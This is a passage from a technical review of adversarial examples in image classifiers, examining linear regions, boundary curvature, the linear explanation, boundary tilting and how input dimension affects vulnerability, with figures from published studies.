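The corresponding counts for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, are 1,364 and 28,222, but this comparison is less reliable. The number of regions times their average area should equal the area of the window. This product is 0.1 for both MNIST networks, but 0.68 and 1.00 for the two Fashion-MNIST networks, which supposedly used the same window.

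Humayun and colleagues found that region statistics varied little between randomly oriented slices, and suggest that one slice might be enough to characterise the regions around an image. One random slice isn't enough to characterise the shape of the boundary, because the boundary bends strongly in only a few directions, which the slice would mostly miss. *SplineCam* computes two-dimensional slices, and *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists extending it efficiently to more dimensions as future work.

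### The width of a facet compared with the margin

The ExactLine counts give a rough estimate of facet size on CIFAR-10. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the linear pieces of three convolutional networks along the straight line from a black image to each test image. With some outliers excluded, the averages were about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces per line. If a typical photograph has a root-mean-square colour value of 0.5, the line is about 27.7 long. The average piece is then 0.011, 0.0077 or 0.0020 long, so a distance of 0.1 would contain about 9, 13 or 51 pieces.

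These figures suggest that a facet is several times narrower than the margin, but the comparison is rough. The margin of 0.1 comes from a different network, the creases may be unevenly spaced, and a line towards black doesn't run along the decision boundary. The count also gives a very slight crease the same weight as a sharp one.

On MNIST, Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest crease and found averages between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of units. For a network with three layers of 64 units, that is 0.002 to 0.008. This is the distance in the direction where a crease is closest, and most paths go much further before meeting one. If the creases had random orientations and evenly spread distances, a path in a random direction would go about 70 times as far in 784 dimensions, or roughly 0.15 to 0.55. The early MNIST attacks described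 above changed each pixel by 0.063 on average, which gives a length of about 1.8 if that was a root-mean-square average. A path as long as the margin would again cross several creases.

A direct measurement would start from a boundary point z and use the exact formula behind these distances. If unit i has pre-activation hᵢ(z) with gradient uᵢ, and P removes the component along the boundary's normal, the nearest point on the facet's plane where the unit switches is |hᵢ(z)|/|Puᵢ| from z. The smallest of these distances over all units is the distance from z to the nearest edge of its facet. Dividing this distance by r gives the facet's size relative to the margin at that point. This requires a gradient for every unit, which takes a lot of computation in a large network, but it doesn't require listing the other regions. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) likewise describes a region by a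 centre and a radius computed without reference to its neighbours.

### Creases that gather near the boundary

Creases may move towards the decision boundary if training continues long enough. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked this with a measure called local complexity. They chose random, mutually perpendicular directions around an image and took a step of length r forwards and backwards along each. They then passed the end points through the network one layer at a time and counted the units whose pre-activations had different signs at different end points. For their CIFAR-10 convolutional network, they used 25 directions and r = 0.005, a twentieth of a margin of 0.1.

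The number of flat pieces around images typically fell, rose and fell again during training. In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, exact slices showed many creases gathering around the decision boundary during the second fall. Resistance to adversarial examples also improved late in training. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to resist them after about 10,000 training steps, and by 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on them as on unaltered images.

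That ResNet-18 had no batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each unit's values during training. Humayun and colleagues report that the late improvement doesn't occur when batch normalisation is used, so the migration may be absent from many ordinary classifiers. They also applied the measure to a transformer with GELU units, which are smooth, so a change of sign marks a bend and not a true crease.

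A dense cluster of creases near the boundary can make the scores change more steeply there without bending the boundary. For example, in F(x, y) = x + 9·ReLU(x − 0.01), the unit switches on at x = 0.01 and the gradient's length jumps from 1 to 10, but the boundary remains the straight line x = 0. The crease runs parallel to the boundary, so uₜ is zero.

There is some evidence for creases of this kind. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites findings that networks whose region count drops tend to become nearly piecewise constant. Their output then has level areas separated by steep slopes, and the creases at the top and bottom of a slope run alongside the boundary. *SplineCam* examined a network trained to compute the signed distance to the surface of a 3D rabbit model. Many units in the network's deeper layers had creases close to the surface where the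 computed distance was zero.

In other cases, dense creases accompany a curved boundary. In the *SplineCam* study, Humayun and colleagues trained two identical networks to represent outlines from the same picture, one simple and one convoluted. The network trained on the convoluted outline had many more regions. Counting the creases near an image classifier's boundary doesn't show whether they bend the boundary or change the slope of F, but the angle between u and g does. A crease with u nearly parallel to g mostly changes the slope, while one with u nearly perpendicular to g bends the boundary.

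## Whether near-linear behaviour explains adversarial examples

A network made of thousands of flat pieces can still act almost like one linear function if its gradient changes little from piece to piece. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks act this way near real images, and that this is why tiny changes fool them. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that extreme non-linearity creates rare pockets of wrong labels. The linear explanation is about the network's class scores, and the decision boundary can be curved even when those scores are nearly linear.

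### How small changes add up

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n colour values, and every weight has the same size m, though some are positive and some negative. An attacker may change each value by at most ε. The most effective choice is to raise the values with positive weights and lower those with negative weights. Each change then adds εm to the score, and the total shift is

εmn.

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the n contributions of size εm cancel, and their sum is typically about εm√n in size. The aligned change therefore has an effect √n times as large, which is about 55 times for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. With ε = 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, the aligned change shifts the score by 12m, compared with about 0.22m for random signs, even though both changes have the same Euclidean length. This difference would explain why noise does so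 much less damage than an attack of the same size.

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the argument into an attack called the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient of the training loss J at the image x once, and moves every colour value by ε in the direction that increases the loss:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇J).

In logistic regression, a change based on the gradient does as much damage as any other change within the same size limit. But the gradient at an image is only useful for attacking a deep network if it remains a good approximation over the whole step.

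With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a softmax classifier, which is linear apart from its final conversion of scores to probabilities, misclassified 99.9% of FGSM examples. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% with ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values. A maxout network trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

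An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, and the two networks often give it the same wrong label. The linear explanation accounts for this, but the pocket explanation does not. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same data resemble the same linear classifier. They made adversarial examples for a maxout network and tested them on a softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same label 84.6% of the time. Agreement with the maxout network was only 54.3% for a radial basis function (RBF) network, a much less linear model whose units respond only near particular points.

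The success of FGSM is weaker evidence for linearity than it may seem. An MNIST step with ε = 0.25 has a length of 7, about four times the estimate of 1.8 for the early attacks described above. The attack succeeds as long as the correct class has lost its lead by the end of the step, whether its score falls steadily or falls slowly at first and then steeply.

### Three claims in one explanation

The explanation combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a trained network is nearly linear over the distance of a typical attack. The second is that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. The third and strongest is that linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks. The third doesn't follow from the other two. A network could be nearly linear around an image but vulnerable because of the direction or steepness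 of its gradient, which linearity doesn't determine.

### Near-linearity around recognised objects

In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) tested the first claim on three ImageNet networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG). For each image, they searched for the smallest change that pushed the correct label out of the network's top five guesses. They then applied only the part of the change inside a box drawn around the object, or only the part outside it. The inside part reduced accuracy about as much as the whole change did. The outside part alone left accuracy about 40 percentage points higher.

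Next, they tested whether the network was linear everywhere. If it were, they reasoned, adding a perturbation η to an image should change the correct class's score by f(η), the score of the perturbation alone. The two quantities were unrelated. This test is stricter than the linear explanation requires, because η alone looks nothing like a photograph and may lie far from one. Even a linear function with an added constant would fail it.

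Luo and colleagues' local test was more relevant. They drew a straight line from the score for the original image to the score for the image with twice the perturbation added, and compared the line's midpoint with the actual score for the image with the perturbation added once. The error was orders of magnitude smaller than in the global test. They concluded that networks are locally linear for changes to the parts of an image that contain a recognised object, and may be non-linear elsewhere. They suggested that this is because ReLU units pass on small changes only where they are already active.

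A comparison at the halfway point can miss some non-linear behaviour. A score that stays level, drops steeply in the middle and levels off again can lie exactly on the straight line between its endpoints at halfway, but far from it on either side. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) avoids this problem with a similar measure for FGSM, which adds up the squared errors at every step, out to twice the perturbation.

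Luo and colleagues also found less agreement between networks than the early MNIST work had suggested. Image changes that were at most slightly visible reduced accuracy to between 10% and 20% on the network they were made for, but in the worst case only to between 40% and 60% on other networks. If all ImageNet networks resembled one linear classifier, this gap should have been smaller.

### Why slices along random directions look flat

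Warde-Farley and Goodfellow (2016) checked for linearity in another way, by plotting the classifier's labels on a two-dimensional slice of input space through an image. Paiton and colleagues list this work among studies that examine only one or two dimensions of the boundary at a time. The result depends heavily on the choice of axes.

If one axis of a two-dimensional slice runs along the boundary's normal and the other is a random tangent direction, the curvature of the plotted line is, on average, the boundary's mean curvature. In the earlier example of a boundary curved in only ten directions, the line would deviate from a straight line by 0.1 only after extending 7.8 to either side, so the slice looks nearly the same as it would for a plane.

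Paiton and colleagues instead chose axes that would reveal irregularities. They used an adversarial direction as one axis of each slice and chose the other so that the slice contained the farthest boundary point they had sampled in the surrounding subspace. These slices are good for finding departures from flatness, but they make them look more common than they are.

### Linear classifiers that resist attack

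Tanay and Griffin tested the claim that linearity is sufficient to produce adversarial examples, using classifiers that are exactly linear. In one experiment, the left half of each 100-by-100-pixel image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. They trained a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, on 5,000 images of each class. The SVM ignored the noisy half and gave equal weight to every pixel in the other half.

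This classifier has no adversarial examples in the usual sense. To reach the boundary from a black-sided image, an attacker has to raise all 5,000 pixels on the right to mid-grey, a change of 0.5 each, and a person would also see the result as halfway between the classes. The formula for adding up small changes still applies, but the gap between the image's score and the boundary is also a sum of 5,000 contributions, so a small ε doesn't close it.

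Tanay and Griffin make the same point about the formula in general. Increasing n increases the effect of the attack, but it can increase the score by the same factor. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels wide, which multiplies n by 51, and trained linear SVMs to tell 3s from 7s at each size. To fool 99% of the test digits, they needed changes of length 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

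Some linear classifiers were vulnerable because of the angle of their boundary. Tanay and Griffin compared each classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, whose boundary lies midway between the average images of the two classes and at right angles to the line joining them. They call the angle between the two boundaries' normals the deviation angle, δ. If a classifier's boundary passes through the midpoint between the class averages, its distance from each average is cos δ times that of the nearest-centroid boundary. The table applies this formula to the angles they report. Regularisation here means a penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting every training image exactly.

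| Linear SVM | Deviation angle | Distance from class average, relative to nearest-centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Half-noise images, 5% corrupted, with regularisation | 3° | 99.9% |
| Half-noise images, 5% corrupted, without regularisation | 87° | 5% |
| MNIST 3s and 7s, strongest regularisation | 4° | 99.7% |
| MNIST 3s and 7s, weakest regularisation | 83° | 13% |
| MNIST 3s and 7s, each pixel normalised first | 86° | 8% |

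Every classifier in the table is linear. The first two have the same number of inputs and differ only in regularisation, yet the first has very weak adversarial examples and the second has strong ones. The changes that fooled the second were barely visible and looked like noise, as they do for deep networks.

Linearity and a large number of pixels are therefore not sufficient for adversarial examples, but Goodfellow and colleagues are still right that a linear classifier can have them. Tanay and Griffin produced an extreme case on MNIST. They rescaled the digits to vary equally in every direction, then trained a linear classifier on them. It had a test error of 1.5%, but a change of length around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to fool it.

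### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin call their own explanation "boundary tilting". Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If a boundary tilts towards a direction in which the images barely vary, it comes closer to all of them, but very few end up on the other side of it.

For example, suppose the images are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in a perpendicular one. Tilting the boundary's normal from 9 to 81 degrees away from the first direction changes the classifier's labels for only 0.2% of the images, so test accuracy would hardly change. But the typical distance from an image to the boundary falls to about a sixth of what it was.

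The same geometry applies to CIFAR-10 margins. Suppose two photographs are 10 apart and a flat boundary crosses the line between them at the midpoint, 5 from each. If the margin, each photograph's shortest distance to the boundary, is 0.1, the cosine of the angle between the boundary's normal and that line is 0.1/5. The angle is therefore 89 degrees, so the boundary must run almost parallel to the line.

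In the linear classifiers, overfitting caused the tilt. Without regularisation, the SVM used tiny variations in the training images to separate the corrupted ones, and those variations were useless on new images. Tanay and Griffin suspected that something similar happens in deep networks, mainly because the adversarial changes look similar in both. This resemblance is weak evidence, and the accuracy tests of Jetley and colleagues described above count against overfitting. But a boundary could also tilt for reasons other than overfitting.

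*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt. This would explain why adversarial examples made for networks trained this way stay closer to the set of realistic images, and why they stay closer still when training uses a stronger attack. The conjecture is about the boundary's angle, so it could hold whether the boundary is flat or curved.

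### How many linear regions an attack crosses

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested near-linearity by using their ExactLine algorithm to count every linear piece of the network along the straight line from an image to an FGSM example with a different label. They compared this count with the count along a line of the same length in a random direction. If the network were exactly linear along either line, that line would have a single piece.

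The FGSM lines crossed many pieces, usually more than the random lines. The networks included some with ordinary training, some with adversarial training using a multi-step attack called PGD, and some trained with DiffAI, which uses guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs. In one set of results, the median ratio of pieces per unit length on FGSM lines to that on random lines was 1.36 for ordinary training, 1.22 for PGD and 0.98 for DiffAI. Even with ordinary training, the lower quartile was 0.99, so for about a quarter of the images the FGSM line crossed no more pieces per unit length than a random one.

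Sotoudeh and Thakur say that this falsifies the linear explanation's fundamental assumption, which they take to be that an image and its adversarial example lie in the same linear region. But Goodfellow and colleagues didn't need an assumption that strong. They described their own network's scores as piecewise linear, and their argument works if the gradient stays roughly the same from piece to piece.

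Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised this and ran a second test. They compared the gradient at the image with the gradient in each piece along the line, weighting longer pieces more heavily. The average error was above 250%, which they took as further evidence against the linear explanation. This result is a more serious challenge than the number of pieces, but the gradient error doesn't translate directly into an error in the predicted score.

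One reason is that only the part of a gradient change that lies along the line affects the score there. In 3,072 dimensions, a change in a random direction typically has about 1/55 of its length along any given line. If the changes were in random directions, an error of 250% would alter the slope along the line by only about 5% of the original gradient's length. The real changes may be better aligned with the attack, but the reported figure doesn't measure their alignment.

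The figure also depends on which gradient Sotoudeh and Thakur used. They describe it as the one FGSM uses, which is the gradient of the loss. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, that gradient becomes about seven times as long when a perfectly linear F falls from 5 to 3, an error of roughly 600%. If they used the gradient of the loss rather than of the scores, the figure could be large even for a linear network. Plotting the predicted and actual scores along each line would avoid both problems.

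### Near-linearity in robust networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far the gradient drifts during an attack. They took a step v from an image x₀, divided it into 100 equal parts, and computed two ratios at each point along the way:

α = |∇N(x₀) − ∇N(x₀ + vᵢ)| / |∇N(x₀)|

α_part = |∇N(x₀ + vᵢ₊₁) − ∇N(x₀ + vᵢ)| / |∇N(x₀)|

Here N is the network's output and vᵢ is the first i hundredths of v. α measures the total change in the gradient since the start, and α_part measures the change over one part. Both are zero for a linear function.

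The tests used two networks built to resist attacks, a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and a Swin-L on ImageNet. Each step changed each colour value by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. A CIFAR-100 step could therefore have a Euclidean length of up to 1.7, many times the margin of a naturally trained network.

Both ratios were very small in random directions. Along the gradient, α_part was still very small, but α was larger because the small changes accumulated. The networks were therefore less linear in the directions that matter to an attacker, as Sotoudeh and Thakur had found by counting pieces. The average α was nearly the same on both datasets, although an ImageNet picture has almost 50 times as many values as one from the other dataset.

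Melamed and colleagues also plotted the class scores along adversarial steps next to the scores predicted by the gradient at the image. In their examples, the actual scores were close to the predictions but not perfectly linear. The scores looked less linear for an image on which AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, had failed. Melamed and colleagues suggest that networks may be less linear in the adversarial directions of images that are hard to attack.

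They add a proof for a simplified case. The network has two layers and a smooth activation function, its training data lie in a flat subspace, and training adjusts only the first layer. Under some further conditions on size, the network is nearly linear in directions perpendicular to the data. Each training step changes a unit's weights by a combination of training images, so the components of the weights perpendicular to the data keep their random starting values. Earlier work had shown that such networks have adversarial examples in these directions. Because the data don't vary in these directions, the result fits boundary tilting and the linear explanation equally well.

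### Many crossings and a small total deviation

Melamed and colleagues, following Bubeck and others (2021), distinguish three scales of distance from an input. At the smallest scale, no ReLU switches on or off, so the network is exactly linear. At the largest, the network is highly non-linear. Typical attacks fall in between, where the path from the input to the adversarial example crosses many boundaries between linear regions, but the gradient may still change little overall.

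The estimate above gives 51 linear pieces, and so 50 crossings between pieces, in a distance of 0.1 for the largest of Sotoudeh and Thakur's CIFAR-10 networks. As a rough example, suppose each crossing changes the slope of F along the path by 0.2%. Even if none of the changes cancel, the slope is only about 10% off by the end, and the predicted change in F is off by about 5%. A network could therefore have many linear pieces along the path and still be nearly linear for an attacker's purposes.

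The number of crossings therefore doesn't conflict with near-linearity, but the gradient error of 250% might, because α measures almost the same thing. Apart from a possible use of the loss, the most likely reason for the difference is that the networks were trained differently. Melamed and colleagues studied only robust networks, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur included naturally trained ones and found that robust training reduced the number of linear pieces by a factor of up to five. So the results of Melamed and colleagues are good evidence that robust networks are nearly linear at this scale, but they provide little evidence about the ordinary networks that the linear explanation was meant to cover.

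Multi-step attacks provide indirect evidence about ordinary networks. On a linear function, FGSM already makes the best possible change within its limit, so taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient each time would gain nothing. But multi-step attacks succeed more often than FGSM. Salvatore and colleagues take this as evidence against the linear explanation and suggest that local non-linearity is a critical factor. The advantage does show that the gradient changes direction during an attack, but not that this change makes the network vulnerable, since a single step is often enough to fool it.

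### Does more linearity mean more vulnerability?

If linearity were the main cause of adversarial examples, a less linear network should be harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues offered the RBF network, which is strongly non-linear, as evidence. FGSM with ε = 0.25 fooled it on 55.4% of MNIST digits, compared with 99.9% for the softmax classifier, and its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%. But RBF networks differ from ordinary ones in other ways, and they generalise poorly. FGSM also takes only one gradient step, which makes it a weak attack on a strongly non-linear model, so the RBF network's true vulnerability may be higher.

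Evidence from training counts against the linear explanation. Adversarially trained networks have fewer linear pieces along an attack and flatter boundaries, yet they are harder to fool. This may be only because robustness produces linearity, but some methods encourage linearity directly. *SORA* (2026) describes one from 2024 called ELLE, which picks two random points near an image and a third on the line between them. It penalises the network if the loss at the third point differs from the value that a straight line would predict. Used during adversarial training, the penalty helps prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks loses its resistance to multi-step ones. Melamed and colleagues also cite several studies in which linearity constraints increased robustness.

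A network can become more linear and more robust at the same time. For a linear F, the margin is F/|∇F|. This formula is accurate for a near-linear network, but the margin could still be 0.1 or 1. A network is easy to fool when its gradient is steep compared with its lead over the rival class. Training can make the gradient both less steep and more constant. So near-linearity helps explain why a one-step attack can find an adversarial example, but not why one exists so close to the image.

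Recent work sometimes assumes, without testing it, that more linear networks are more vulnerable to adversarial examples. For example, *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) measures a network's linearity by how much accuracy it loses under FGSM. The paper studies "unlearnable examples", images altered so that networks trained on them learn little of use. For ResNet-18 networks trained on mixtures of clean and altered images, every method tested increased the loss of accuracy, and the paper concludes that all of them make networks more linear. By the same measure, adversarial training would make networks less linear, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found the opposite by counting linear pieces. To separate linearity from steepness, an experiment would have to vary α while holding F/|∇F| fixed, and then measure the actual distance to the boundary.

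## How the number of pixels changes the answer

A boundary can be almost flat over the distance an attacker has to move an image, but strongly curved over the distance random noise has to move it. The attacker goes straight to the nearest boundary point, and the distance to that point is called the margin. Random noise has to go much further to reach the same boundary, and the distance grows with the number of pixels. If it has to go fifty margins, for example, a bend that hardly matters for the attacker can matter a great deal for the noise.

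### How much curvature matters to random noise

In d dimensions, a random direction typically has about 1/√d of its length along the boundary's normal, so random noise needs a length of about r√d to cross a flat boundary at distance r. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 colour values, so if r = 0.1, the noise needs a length of about 5.5, which is 55 times the distance to the boundary. Noise of this length changes each colour value by about 0.1, the same as r. The two are about equal for any number of pixels, because noise with a standard deviation of σ per value moves an image by about σ along the normal.

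Almost all of the noise's length runs sideways, along the boundary. Over a random sideways move of length s, a boundary with mean curvature κ̄ departs from its tangent plane by κ̄s²/2 on average. For s = r√d, the departure is κ̄r²d/2, which equals the whole margin when

κ̄ = 2/(rd).

For r = 0.1 and d = 3,072, this critical mean curvature is about 0.0065. A boundary with curvature 1 in twenty directions and zero in all the others would reach it. If an attacker moved sideways by one margin along one of the twenty curved directions, the boundary there would be only 5% of a margin from its tangent plane. With random noise of length 5.5, the boundary would curve away from that plane by a full margin, enough to reach the noisy image.

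The effect on error rates follows from the same formula. Noise crosses the boundary when its component along the normal, measured in standard deviations, exceeds r/σ − κ̄dσ/2. The table gives the share of noisy copies of an image that cross when σ = r = 0.1, assuming that the curvature stays constant and that the bend always has its average size:

| Mean curvature | Share of noisy copies that cross |
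|---|---|
| 0.0065 | 50% |
| 0.0033 | 31% |
| 0 | 16% |
| −0.0033 | 7% |
| −0.0065 | 2.3% |

With a mean curvature of −0.0065, even stronger noise would not raise the share above 2.3%. Stronger noise would move the image further along the normal, but the boundary would recede faster.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image. If the margin were still 0.1, noise would need a length of 39, and the critical mean curvature would fall to 0.00013. However, the sum of the principal curvatures at the critical point is about 2/r, or 20, at both sizes. So more pixels make the boundary more curved for noise only if the added directions increase the boundary's total curvature.

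### Random subspaces and the √(d/m) law

Between the attacker and random noise lies a mixed case, in which the attacker may use only combinations of m random patterns. If m = 1, the change is random noise of adjustable strength. If m = d, it is an ordinary attack. A random subspace of m dimensions contains about √(m/d) of the normal's length, so the shortest change that crosses a flat boundary from inside the subspace has a length of about

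r√(d/m).

With m = d/100, for example, the attacker needs ten margins.

In their 2016 paper on random noise, Fawzi and colleagues proved this law for linear classifiers, up to two factors that depend on m and on δ, which sets the chance of failure. With L classes, the law holds with a probability above 1 − 2(L + 1)δ, so for ten classes δ must be below 0.045 to guarantee anything. For δ = 0.05 and m of at least 250, the squares of the two factors lie between 0.8 and 1.3. For a single random direction and the same δ, the guarantee is loose, allowing anything from 0.31 to 33 times r√d.

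The law extends to curved boundaries, with slightly wider limits, if every nearby pairwise boundary satisfies

κr ≤ 0.2m/(ζ₂d).

Here ζ₂ is the square of the upper factor, which is never below 1, and κ is the curvature from the largest-ball definition described at the start. For m = 1, the limit on κ has the same form as the critical mean curvature, a constant divided by rd. But it applies to the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary, so it is much stricter than a limit on the average. With r = 0.1 and m = d/100, κ can be at most 0.02. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. A boundary with curvature 1 in a single direction would have a κ fifty times the limit, but its mean curvature would be only 0.0003 and the law would still be a good approximation.

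Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on four networks. For each of 1,000 images, they chose a random subspace, searched for the shortest change inside it that altered the label, and divided its length by the margin. They then multiplied the average ratio by √(m/d), which should give 1 if the law is exact. The table lists the results with their standard deviations across images:

| Network and dataset | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/64 | m = d/100 |
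|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The law holds to within 10% throughout. Values slightly above 1 don't necessarily indicate curvature, because averaging the ratio over random subspaces raises it. For an exactly flat boundary and m = 8, roughly as in the last MNIST entry, the average would be 1.11.

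Fawzi and colleagues took the close agreement as a sign that the boundaries have limited curvature. This inference is reasonable for changes of up to ten margins, but random noise has to be 55 margins long to reach the boundary on CIFAR-10 and nearly 400 on ImageNet. At the critical mean curvature, a boundary departs from its plane by an average of only r/m over a distance of r√(d/m). In the last column, this departure is 3% of the margin for CIFAR-10 and less than 0.1% for ImageNet. A boundary could therefore show the same close agreement and still bend enough to matter for random noise.

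The law also implies that an attacker needs little freedom in choosing the change. In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues built a change entirely from shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". These patterns aren't random, but they span a subspace with d/m = 228, for which the law predicts a change about 15 times the margin. The network labelled the altered image "pineapple", and the words were too faint to see.

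### Predicting the nearest error from noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned the calculation around. They measured how often noise fools a network and used the result to predict how far away the nearest error is. Their noise was Gaussian, meaning that each colour value changes independently by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. If the errors fill a half-space, which is everything on the far side of one plane, and a share μ of noisy copies land in it, the plane's distance from the image is

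−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the distance is 0.23. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the noisy copies themselves are about 5.5 from the image, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. In three dimensions, a typical copy would be only 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. Many pixels thus make a modest error rate in noise look surprisingly mild compared with a successful attack.

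To test the prediction, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error within a distance of 1. They tested a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, including versions trained on noisy images. Most points lay close to the line predicted for a half-space. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as a linear model's errors would be, so explaining them doesn't require any strange property of the boundary.

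The formula fits individual images less well. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 received the label "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But another attack found the label "indri" at only 0.024. A half-space that close would contain 38% of the noisy copies, and Ford and colleagues don't report what share were actually labeled "indri". For their CIFAR-10 example, they report an error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04 and mistakenly give the predicted distance as 0.081. The formula gives 0.115, and the attack found an error at 0.159.

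The fit also limits the mean curvature, more tightly than the subspace test does. At an error rate of 1%, noise on a CIFAR-10 image is about 24 margins long. Under the constant-curvature formula above, a boundary at the critical mean curvature would be 16% further away than the half-space prediction, and one with the negative of that curvature would be 24% closer. Much stronger negative curvature is hard to reconcile with the experiment, because beyond about 1.35 times the critical value no amount of noise would produce an error rate of 1%. For a margin of 0.1, that puts the mean curvature above roughly −0.009. This limit assumes that the noise crosses the same piece of boundary as the attack, but a more distant class could also cause some of the errors.

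The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was furthest from the line, with errors further away than predicted. Either positive mean curvature or several flat boundaries would have this effect. If nine planes at equal distances shared the 1% error rate, each would be about 30% further away than the formula for a single plane predicts. An adversarially trained MNIST network did not fit the pattern at all. It resisted small changes, yet at σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for a naturally trained network. Ford and colleagues explain that such a network can learn to threshold its inputs, which makes it strongly non-linear.

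A related theorem needs no assumption about the boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all sets of errors with the same error rate μ in Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a half-space gives the largest median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error. That distance is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) for any network. The median distances for five networks were close to this limit. The theorem limits the distance only from noisy images, not from clean ones.

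*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar result for artificial data spread evenly over a sphere. For a given error rate, the average distance to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere that a plane cuts off. Three trained networks came close to this maximum. The result traces adversarial examples to the error rate and the data, and it holds for any kind of classifier.

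### Gradient size and image size

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, object that photographs don't spread evenly in this way. Neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases, and a sharper picture should be easier to classify. They therefore look for the cause in the networks.

They correct the formula of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which changing each of n values by ε shifts a score by εmn, where m is the size of the weights. The usual way of choosing starting weights makes m shrink as 1/√n, to keep signals at a steady size from layer to layer, so the shift grows only as ε√n.

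Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same square root applies to a wide class of deep ReLU networks before training, almost regardless of architecture. The Euclidean length of each class score's gradient doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so the same lead in score gives about the same Euclidean margin in a large image as in a small one. The larger image spreads that distance over more values, so each value needs to change less. Their proof doesn't cover the skip connections of residual networks, and average pooling, which replaces groups of values with their mean, makes the gradients smaller.

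To test whether the pattern holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels wide by copying each pixel, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's components grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became correspondingly more vulnerable, while their accuracy stayed the same. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 0.08% of its range, about a fifth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

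Copying pixels adds no information. A network that first averaged each block of copies would be exactly as vulnerable to changes of a given size per value as the original network. The growth in vulnerability therefore comes from how the networks learned to use the extra inputs. In support of this, stronger adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it, although accuracy began to fall around that point. On 12 classes of ImageNet pictures, adversarial training at full resolution also gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness than shrinking the pictures first.

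Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers needed the same change per pixel to misclassify small and enlarged MNIST digits, so the square-root relationship doesn't hold for all trained classifiers. This is compatible with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' results if regularisation explains the difference.

Like the loss's Hessian, the gradient of the loss depends on the scale of the scores, so a larger gradient doesn't always mean a shorter margin. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average gradient size predicted vulnerability almost perfectly across several training methods on CIFAR-10. They also found that gradients shrank on training images during training but grew on test images, and that the gap between the two increased as √d. They suggest that away from the training images, networks' gradients may return to what they were before training. If so, theorems about untrained networks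 could still be informative about how trained networks behave on new photographs.

### Theorems about random networks

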